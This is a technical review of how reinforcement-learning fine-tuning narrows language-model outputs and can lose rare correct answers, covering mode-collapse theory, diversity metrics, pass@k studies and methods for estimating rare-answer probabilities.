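Huang, Li and colleagues use the result to choose among several reward models of unknown quality. Their algorithm estimates how well the policy from each reward model performs under human judgement and collects more data with the best policy. A version that needs less computation uses win rates instead of estimated values. The algorithm can also choose a policy trained offline on the data collected so far, so it can stop relying on the proxies once its own data are better. They tested it by training T5 models to summarise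 text. This approach needs the proxy to give good answers to the right prompts, which image inclusion does not require, but the proxy does not need to match the expert's distribution exactly.

### Why common answers pull ahead

A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training, even when the reward is correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives a simple equation for this. Suppose training adjusts a separate score for each answer, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the objective is the average reward without a KL penalty. As training proceeds in very small steps, the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

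d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an answer's *advantage*, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, so a common answer gains on an equally good rare one.

In the earlier treatment example, two suitable treatments start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.003, and a single unsuitable option has the remaining probability. Both suitable treatments have an advantage of about 0.70 at first, but the common one's score increases 100 times as fast. When the unsuitable option's probability has fallen to 1%, the common treatment is about 1,500 times as likely as the rare one. The KL-penalised optimum would have kept the ratio at 100.

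The paper goes too far in calling this collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. If every answer has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. In the treatment example, the advantages shrink as the unsuitable option disappears, so the ratio grows more and more slowly rather than exponentially. Random sampling can break a tie, but the resulting loss of coverage comes from sampling as well as from the objective.

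The proposed correction, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by its current probability. The extra factor of p then cancels, and the policy can settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards. The two suitable treatments would each have a probability of 0.50. The method requires rewards that are never negative and have a meaningful zero. Rewards of 1 and 0 from an automatic checker qualify, but Bradley-Terry scores do not, because adding a constant to all of them would change the proportions without changing the preferences.

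In practice, the method estimates each treatment's probability from its share of a group of samples. If five of 16 samples name the common treatment and one names the rare one, dividing by their shares gives rewards of 3.2 and 16 per sample, so both treatments receive the same total reward. But a treatment with a probability of 0.003 appears in only 5% of such groups, and the correction has no effect on it in the others.

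Experiments with language models suggest that the correction can greatly increase coverage. On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, the researchers added it to GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal inference, from 32% to 90% on 3D reconstruction and from 10% to 61% on Boolean logic. With groups of only four samples, the share on causal inference was 18%, little better than with ordinary GRPO. These puzzles suit the method because a program can check each solution and tell whether two are the same, whereas distinct diagnoses in long replies would be harder to count.

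### Losing the best answer while reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, can make coverage exponentially worse even with a KL penalty. Their proof assumes a correct reward and exact gradients, meaning those that infinitely many samples would give, so the result cannot be due to sampling error or a faulty reward model.

The construction has one prompt. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6, so response coverage is 6. A runner-up has a slightly lower reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. Many useless answers with zero reward share the remaining probability of 1/2. The average reward is about 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of about 0.5. However, the runner-up's score rises twice as fast because that answer is twice as likely. Its lead grows as probability moves away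 from the useless answers. The average reward rises throughout this phase, while the best answer's probability falls almost to zero.

For the policy to reach and stay within ε of the maximum reward, it must first pass through this phase and then recover. The theorem gives these bounds for a learning rate of 0.2 with a KL penalty:

| ε | Runner-up's reward | Response coverage at the low point | Minimum number of steps |
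|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | between 1.7 and 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | between 390 and 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | between 10 billion and 220 billion | 57 billion |

The growth is exponential, but the bounds show severe collapse only when the two best answers are nearly tied. At ε = 0.01, they do not prove that coverage gets worse than its starting value of 6. A developer who cares only about reward may not mind losing an answer that scores 0.003 more than the alternative. The loss matters more when the reward understates the difference in quality, for example if a grader scores generic medical advice almost as highly as the correct diagnosis.

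Best-of-N avoids this difficulty because it always samples from the starting model. With 17 samples, it has a 95% chance of including the best answer, regardless of ε.

### Why a fixed penalty acts too late

The policy can get within ε of the maximum reward only if the KL penalty is weak. At the optimum, the odds of the best answer against the runner-up are ½ · exp(3ε/β). Getting within ε requires odds of at least 2 to 1, so β can be at most about 2.2ε, or 0.0022 for ε = 0.001.

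A penalty this weak does little while the best answer is disappearing. Once that answer is 1,000 times less likely than at the start, the penalty adds only 0.0022 · ln 1,000, or about 0.015 points, to the incentive to restore it, compared with an incentive of nearly 1 point to move from a useless answer to the runner-up. The gradient also multiplies each answer's incentive by its probability, and the best answer's probability is tiny by then. The penalty eventually becomes strong enough to matter, but only after most of the damage has occurred.

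A stronger penalty would keep the best answer common enough to learn from, but would also stop the policy from improving very far. Huang, Jiang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by regularly *resetting the reference*. The policy trains for a while with a strong penalty, becomes the new reference policy, and then trains again. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the policy after T rounds is

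π_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference policy. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same final target as one round at β = 0.1. The difference is the route. Each round's target is close to its starting point, so the training signal stays strong, and along the exact path the highest-scoring answers never become less likely.

The theory's illustration uses a larger reward gap than the proof, 1 against 0.8, and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best answer. It has 102 possible answers and involves no language model. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting it every ten steps reduced it to 520.

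### What reference resets do not protect

The guarantee still holds if rounds fall short of their optimum, but only by a very small amount. With a starting response coverage of 1,000 and 100 rounds, each policy must be within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats of its target. Every policy then keeps at least half of the starting probability of an optimal answer on at least 79% of prompts. The theorem does not cover the remaining prompts, up to 21% of the total, which could include all those about patients with a rare illness.

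Huang, Jiang and colleagues mostly assume a simplified model to show that actual algorithms can meet the condition. Training changes only how this model weights its fixed internal features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The analysis also treats each response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens.

Wrong rewards are a greater concern for proxy feedback, because resets preserve the answers the reward ranks highest rather than those an expert would choose. Suppose raters score the rare illness 2.2 points below the common one. One round at β = 1 multiplies the odds against the rare illness by 9. Ten rounds with resets multiply them by about 3.5 billion, because the original reference policy no longer limits how far the model can move. Resets therefore make most sense when the reward is reliable and the main difficulty is reaching its optimum.

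Some developers already reset the reference when training language models to reason. Huang, Jiang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL among the examples, and the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models use the current policy as the reference in their loss. ProRL introduced resets because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning. This fits part of the theory but does not show that rare correct answers survived. Average reward can rise while the best answer disappears, so a developer who wants to know whether correct answers survive would have to track their probability during training.

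## How much diversity each training stage removes

Tracking the probability of a correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct. Most studies of trained models instead measure *output diversity*, or how much the responses to a prompt differ from one another. A program can calculate this for any prompt without an expert. Diversity scores are good evidence of when a model's responses become more alike, but much weaker evidence of whether the model can still produce an expert's answer.

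### Four measures of diversity

Researchers sample several responses to each prompt, score how much they differ, and average the scores over prompts. Four scoring methods are common, and each measures a different kind of variety.

*Distinct n-grams* measures variety in wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The score is the number of different n-grams in the responses divided by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. The division corrects for length, since longer responses contain more different n-grams by chance.

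*Embedding distance* measures variety in content. A separate neural network turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, so it is 0 if all the embeddings point the same way.

*Logical diversity* uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 if all responses imply each other, about 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other more than they agree.

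The *Vendi score* turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of different responses:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ · log λ)

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of responses. Sixteen identical responses score 1, and 16 completely dissimilar ones score 16. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, the score is 1.26. Researchers often calculate the similarities from the same embeddings they use for the embedding distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

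The scores can easily disagree. Two replies to the patient in the diagnosis example might differ only in the illness they name. They would contradict each other on the point that matters, but they would share nearly all their n-grams and probably have similar embeddings. Sixteen replies that all name the common illness, each in a different style, would have varied wording but little logical diversity. Logical diversity comes closest to what a patient cares about, but the classifier compares sentences rather than whole replies, so it can miss a contradiction between sentences that it never pairs.

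### Early disagreement over the cause

In 2022, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus drew attention to *mode collapse*, a model's tendency to favour one or a few kinds of answer when many are valid. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus suspected RLHF, but it later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples instead.

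A reply on the forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 disappeared. On a handful of other prompts, the tuned models were not consistently more certain about the next token than the untuned ones. A commenter objected that next-token uncertainty is the wrong measure, because a model may have many possible wordings at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The same commenter had found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than its predecessor.

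Both sides may have been right about different kinds of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the diversity of token predictions from that of complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts with the same model after further training with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Among summaries of the same post, RLHF greatly reduced the variety of n-grams and embeddings but made no meaningful difference to logical diversity. It also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike.

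In initial experiments on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect the measures, which were designed for short texts, are at fault. RLHF also made the responses longer, which distorts most of the scores. These experiments are therefore weak evidence either way.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient β to preserve diversity instead lowered both performance and the diversity of summaries of the same post. In theory, a strong enough penalty should restore the supervised model's variety, so the trained policies were probably some way from the theoretical optimum.

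### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with the supervised model it started from, so their results don't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues could measure this because the developers of Olmo 3 published the model after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summarisation, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, creative writing and contested topics. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The base model's embedding diversity was 11% lower with these settings than with its recommended settings, a much smaller drop than training caused.

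All 13 versions come from one base model with no post-training. The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its supervised stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

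The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before measuring diversity, so the figures cover only the final answers.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
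| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Sets of 16 responses had an average Vendi score of about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

The 38% for Instruct is a net loss, because the developers started its supervised stage from the Think model that had already lost 62%. Supervised fine-tuning removed the most diversity in the Think line but restored some in the Instruct line, which suggests that the examples matter at least as much as the training method. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think line to its use of only two teacher models. This is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in subject matter and format, and no experiment changed only the number of teachers.

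DPO had little effect on the Think line, probably for a similar reason, as little diversity was left to remove. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The 93% retained by the RL-Zero models is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also improved much less, and diversity is easier to preserve when training changes little else. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In creative writing, a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their rewards also came mostly from automatic checks rather than raters' preferences, so the result is not good evidence about RLHF on proxy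 feedback.

How much diversity a model appears to lose also depends on the diversity metric. On creative writing, the Think line's n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and its logical diversity barely changed, from 1.16 to 1.12. The stories' wording became more varied, but their content became more similar.

The diversity measures also disagree on value-laden questions. On PRISM, whose prompts include contested topics, the final Think and Instruct models had 78% less embedding diversity than the base model. This is one of the largest losses, slightly smaller than the loss on XSum, a summarisation task. Yet PRISM's logical diversity fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and to 0.95 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether the remaining contradictions are different opinions or incoherence. The 78% loss is therefore strong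 evidence that the texts became more similar, but weaker evidence that they now express a single opinion.

Written reasoning might narrow the answers by leading every response to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. They conclude that this restored no diversity on any task. The change was tiny on most tasks. On PRISM, embedding diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

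But the paper's own summarisation results contradict the general claim. Without reasoning, diversity on Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it roughly doubled on the two other summarisation tasks. The summaries also became much worse. On Reddit posts, a model judge preferred them to the reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore have come from different mistakes.

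### How much of the lost diversity was error

Most of the diversity that training removes may not be worth keeping. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the apparent loss is largely due to quality control and a change in how models present information. A tuned model may put into one long answer what the base model spreads over several. "Overton pluralism" refers to a single response that covers the range of reasonable views. If all 16 replies to the patient listed the three illnesses and explained how to tell them apart, diversity would be close to zero, but every reader would learn about the rare one. This benefit is lost if the replies leave the rare illness out.

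Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a diversity score that counts only good responses in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe a program's input but leave its purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test. The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of samples.

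Preference-tuned models scored higher overall than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but their valid programs included more duplicates. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, of which 8 are different, for a score of 25%. A tuned model that writes 28 valid programs, of which 14 are different, scores 44% even though it repeats itself more. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the measured improvement, and the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning alone was not statistically significant.

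This benefits someone who wants many working programs. However, running without errors is a weak test. The equivalent for diagnoses would accept any illness that exists, including both of the wrong ones.

Karouzos and colleagues applied a stricter test to six tasks with checkable answers, measuring embedding diversity among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones. If training removes only errors, diversity among the correct responses should stay the same. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions about its form, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among correct responses. The share was 57–64% in mathematics but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They report 38% for MBPP, another programming set, but their averages for the final models imply a little over 60%.

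The HumanEval figure is also uncertain because it includes only problems with at least two correct responses, and the base model solved few problems. It therefore compares the base model's correct programs on a small set of problems with the tuned models' on a much larger set.

Even so, errors don't explain all of the narrowing, which also occurs among correct responses. On GSM8K, this makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points, though the Think model was still far more accurate.

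The objection is hardest to assess for contested questions. These have no agreed list of correct answers, so nobody can split the 78% loss on PRISM into removed mistakes and removed opinions in the same way.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking a second model can fill gaps in the first model's answers only if the two models have different gaps. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected responses from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests and reported detailed results for 25 of those models. Each model answered each request 50 times. Within a single model, the average embedding similarity between responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to describe a phone case.

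Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other models, but developers do not publish enough to confirm this. The comparison also doesn't show which training stage made the models alike.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one request normally are. *Artificial Hivemind* gives 0.1–0.2 for randomly paired responses, but its current version says this only illustrates the scale and is not a matched baseline. To get a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) selected pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was still 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

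Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some convergence remains, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither paper compares the models with a matched group of people, who might also give similar answers.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the responses form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses to almost the same request from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 81% of the responses, but there were also 36 other comparisons. They conclude that the alternatives are available without retraining.

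Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in the 132 responses that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Most of these lists came from five models. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river. The rare comparisons appeared mainly in the kind of combined answer that Lake and colleagues describe, so someone who asks for just one metaphor will rarely see them.

### Diversity without the expert's answer

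In the diagnosis example, we can calculate exactly how diversity relates to coverage. The simplest score is the chance that two independent responses name different illnesses:

| Policy | Common, second and rare illness | Chance that two responses differ | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90, 0.099, 0.001 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| Rare illness deleted | 0.901, 0.099, 0 | 17.9% | 0% |
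| Two wrong answers, equally likely | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Specialist | 0.04, 0.01, 0.95 | 9.6% | 95% |

Deleting the correct diagnosis from a policy's responses barely changes its diversity score. Of the four policies, the most diverse never gives the correct diagnosis, and the specialist is the least diverse. Small changes are even harder to detect in a sample of 16 responses, because a sample that small seldom includes the rare illness.

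Karouzos and colleagues' results show that real models can also lose diversity while either gaining or losing correct answers. On the algebra problems, the final Think model had 58% less embedding diversity than the base model, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 responses rose from 76% to 79%. Some of that gain may come from overlap between the test problems and the training data.

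On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and had no measurable overlap, the Think model had 79% less embedding diversity. The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Accuracy on a single response fell only from 10.0% to 8.6%, so someone who asked each question once would hardly have noticed the change.

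## Testing whether an answer is absent, rare or just not the default

A model that does not give the expert's answer may be unable to produce it, may produce it only once in thousands of attempts, or may produce it only when asked for it. Sampling the same prompt many times shows how rare the answer is. Instructing the model to take a particular view shows whether prompting can elicit the answer. Asking for a ranked list of answers shows whether the model includes the expert's answer but ranks it too low.

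### What repeated sampling can establish

The usual score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Drawing only k responses gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. For example, if 2 of 10 responses are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain neither, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

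If none of the n samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every k, but the answer may still have a positive probability. Setting the chance of seeing no hits, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives an upper limit on the answer's probability, p, at 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, p could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the probability of the rare illness in the diagnosis example. Sampling can therefore prove that a model can produce an answer, but not that the answer is absent.

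The limit also applies only to the settings that produced the samples. The two best-known studies of this kind both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If each illness were a single token, that temperature would lower the rare illness from 0.1% to about one in 86,000 and raise the common one from 90% to 97.5%. Nucleus sampling would then discard everything except the common illness, because its probability alone exceeds the 95% cutoff. To find out what a model can produce, it helps to also sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

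### Which problems reinforcement learning gains and loses

Researchers have mostly used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the answers in this setting, so any loss of correct answers comes from the training process rather than from raters' mistakes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with k up to 128 or 1,024 depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a block of about 50 programming problems,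 another trained model failed on four that its starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not.

The losses were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and tested it on 821 new competition problems. The starting model solved 69.1% of them within 256 attempts. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10% to 27–28% without reducing this share, which was 69.2–69.7% after training. With GRPO, training from step 150 to step 450 raised single-attempt accuracy from 25.1% to 28.3% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts from 68.3% to 63.9%.

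With a KL penalty (β = 0.001), single-attempt accuracy was similar to that without one, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, because a penalty should, if anything, preserve coverage. However, this is one comparison with a very weak penalty, so it provides little evidence about stronger ones.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, drew many more samples and tracked each question separately, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average. They used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics, 16,384 on the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection, and 2,048 on other tasks. The table counts a question as solved if at least one sample was correct.

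| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the two largest lost only about 1% of those they could solve before. ProRL lost 7%, even though its training included a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. The comparison includes no version of ProRL trained without the resets, so they may still have limited the loss.

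Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model answers a question correctly once in 8,192 attempts on average, a batch of 8,192 samples has a 37% chance of containing no correct answer. So two batches from the same model would also differ in which questions were solved. But this noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses were more common for every model.

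Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many attempts a user can make. On difficult graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was correct 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL was correct 28% of the time on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. Within 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40% of these puzzles and ProRL solved 30%.

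The result closest to a missing diagnosis comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The starting model answered 101 of 433 questions correctly at least once in 2,048 attempts. An earlier version of ProRL failed to solve 26 of these and solved three others. Losing about a quarter is a lot, but a language model judged the responses, and even rare errors matter over 2,048 attempts. If the judge accepted one in 10,000 wrong answers, about 19% of the questions that a model could never answer would count as solved.

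Coverage also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

### Lucky guesses at large k

A high pass@k may only show that a model guesses widely. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Random guessing among the 30 would have a 97% chance of finding the right answer within 100 attempts. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved every problem in the set.

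They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least a fraction τ of the time. The two scores are closely related:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ from 0 to 1

pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ. The average τ under these weights is 1/(k + 1), so a large k mostly measures whether a model is ever right. On mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the starting model answered 15% correctly at least one time in five, compared with 23% after GRPO. For problems answered correctly at least four times in five, the figures were 1% and 12%.

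This measures reliability well, but it cannot find rare answers. At a threshold of one in five, or even one in a hundred, the rare illness counts as missing whether its probability is 0.001 or zero. A better check for guessing is to compare how often the model names the illness for different patients. If it does so once in 1,000 responses for this patient and equally often for patients with unrelated symptoms, it is probably guessing. If it names the illness ten times as often for this patient as for the others, the symptoms must be affecting its answer.

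Another check is to read the reasoning to see whether correct answers were lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues did this for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six, after they left out one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain most of the starting models' successes on these problems, although the number checked was small. Programming results are also hard to dismiss as luck, because a program must pass every test.

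*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. By this standard, training improved the score at every k, which is evidence against a general loss of reasoning ability. This result matters less to a doctor who can test each suggested diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis is useful even if the reasoning behind it is poor.

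### The dispute in 2026

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the disagreement fundamental and unresolved. One argument it reports is that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can solve because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. This argument is weak because the base model gives every token a nonzero probability, so training could make an answer a billion times more likely without introducing any token choice outside that distribution.

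*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the range of problems a model can solve may shrink at some stages of training and expand at others. Wu and colleagues' checkpoints show some of this, but the gains were small and did not last. With 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 21 of 30 problems at the start of training, 22 midway and 20 at the end. On the larger OlympiadBench, the share it solved fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

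*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups prompts by how well the starting model handles them, from easily solved to unsolvable. It attributes the losses to borderline prompts, where correct answers are possible but rare and the trained model settles on a different answer. This fits the equation in which common answers gain probability faster than equally good rare ones. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

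The pass@k results above come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly released in 2024 and 2025. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures, so these results do not establish a limit on what trained models can do. But the proofs do not settle the dispute, because the base models might already have been able to produce them. Testing this would require sampling those base models on the same problems, perhaps an enormous number of times.

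### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A researcher can calculate the exact probability of a finished reply under a model without sampling, even if that probability is 10⁻⁵⁰. Wu and colleagues used a version of this test on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. For AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of these solutions rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. For a 1,000-token solution, that increase would make the text about 10⁹⁶ times less likely.

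That number covers only one of the many possible wordings that reach the same answer. The test is therefore good evidence that training moved the model away from this kind of solution, but it does not give the probability that the model solves the problem.

When the answer is short, such as a diagnosis, one can start the model's reply with "The most likely diagnosis is" and read the probability the model gives each possible diagnosis. These probabilities are exact for that opening, but may be quite different from the probabilities after the model has reasoned about the case for a page.

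*Importance sampling* can estimate the total probability of a rare answer. The idea is to draw responses from a second distribution, q, that gives the answer more often, and then correct for the difference:

P(answer) ≈ average of π(y | x)/q(y) over the samples, counting samples without the answer as zero

Suppose a hint in the prompt makes the model name the rare illness half the time. If each diagnosis were a single token, every hit would have a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 50 of 100 samples would be hits, so the estimate would be close to 0.001, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 responses for the same precision. In long replies the weights vary enormously, so a few samples can dominate the average. The estimate can also be too low if the hint leads to only some of the ways the model would give the answer without the hint.

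Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares ways to estimate how often a small language model's top choice is a given token when its input is random. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the token, beat a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. These results do not carry over directly to a missing diagnosis, where the input is fixed and the randomness is in a long response.

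### When an answer appears only on request

An answer that a model rarely gives by default may become common when the prompt asks for it. *Default collapse* means that one perspective dominates when the prompt does not ask for any, and *steerability* is the model's ability to give another on request. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training that changes a model's default also damages its steerability.

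They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural-value dimensions:

- acceptance of unequal authority
- individual or group interests
- comfort with uncertainty
- achievement or quality of life
- long-term or short-term aims
- freedom or restraint in enjoying life

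They trained one copy of a model toward each side of each dimension, for 12 runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

The models answered each test question with a neutral prompt and with instructions to follow one side. A separate prompt tested *recognition* by asking only which action expressed a given side. A question counted as steerable or recognised if the model got it right for both sides. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, and the last column gives the results after extra training on recognition questions alone.

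| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The other two models also became less steerable, including on the work and family questions. Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise the requested view. In a smaller group of failures, the model recognised the view but still chose the other action, which looks more like refusal. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss of steerability.

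However, a model that fails the recognition test may still understand the view. A model that had forgotten what individualism means would have to guess, and would get both sides right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned models scored well below that on both steering and recognition. They must often have picked the trained side whatever the prompt asked, perhaps because training on two-option questions taught them to ignore the rest of the prompt.

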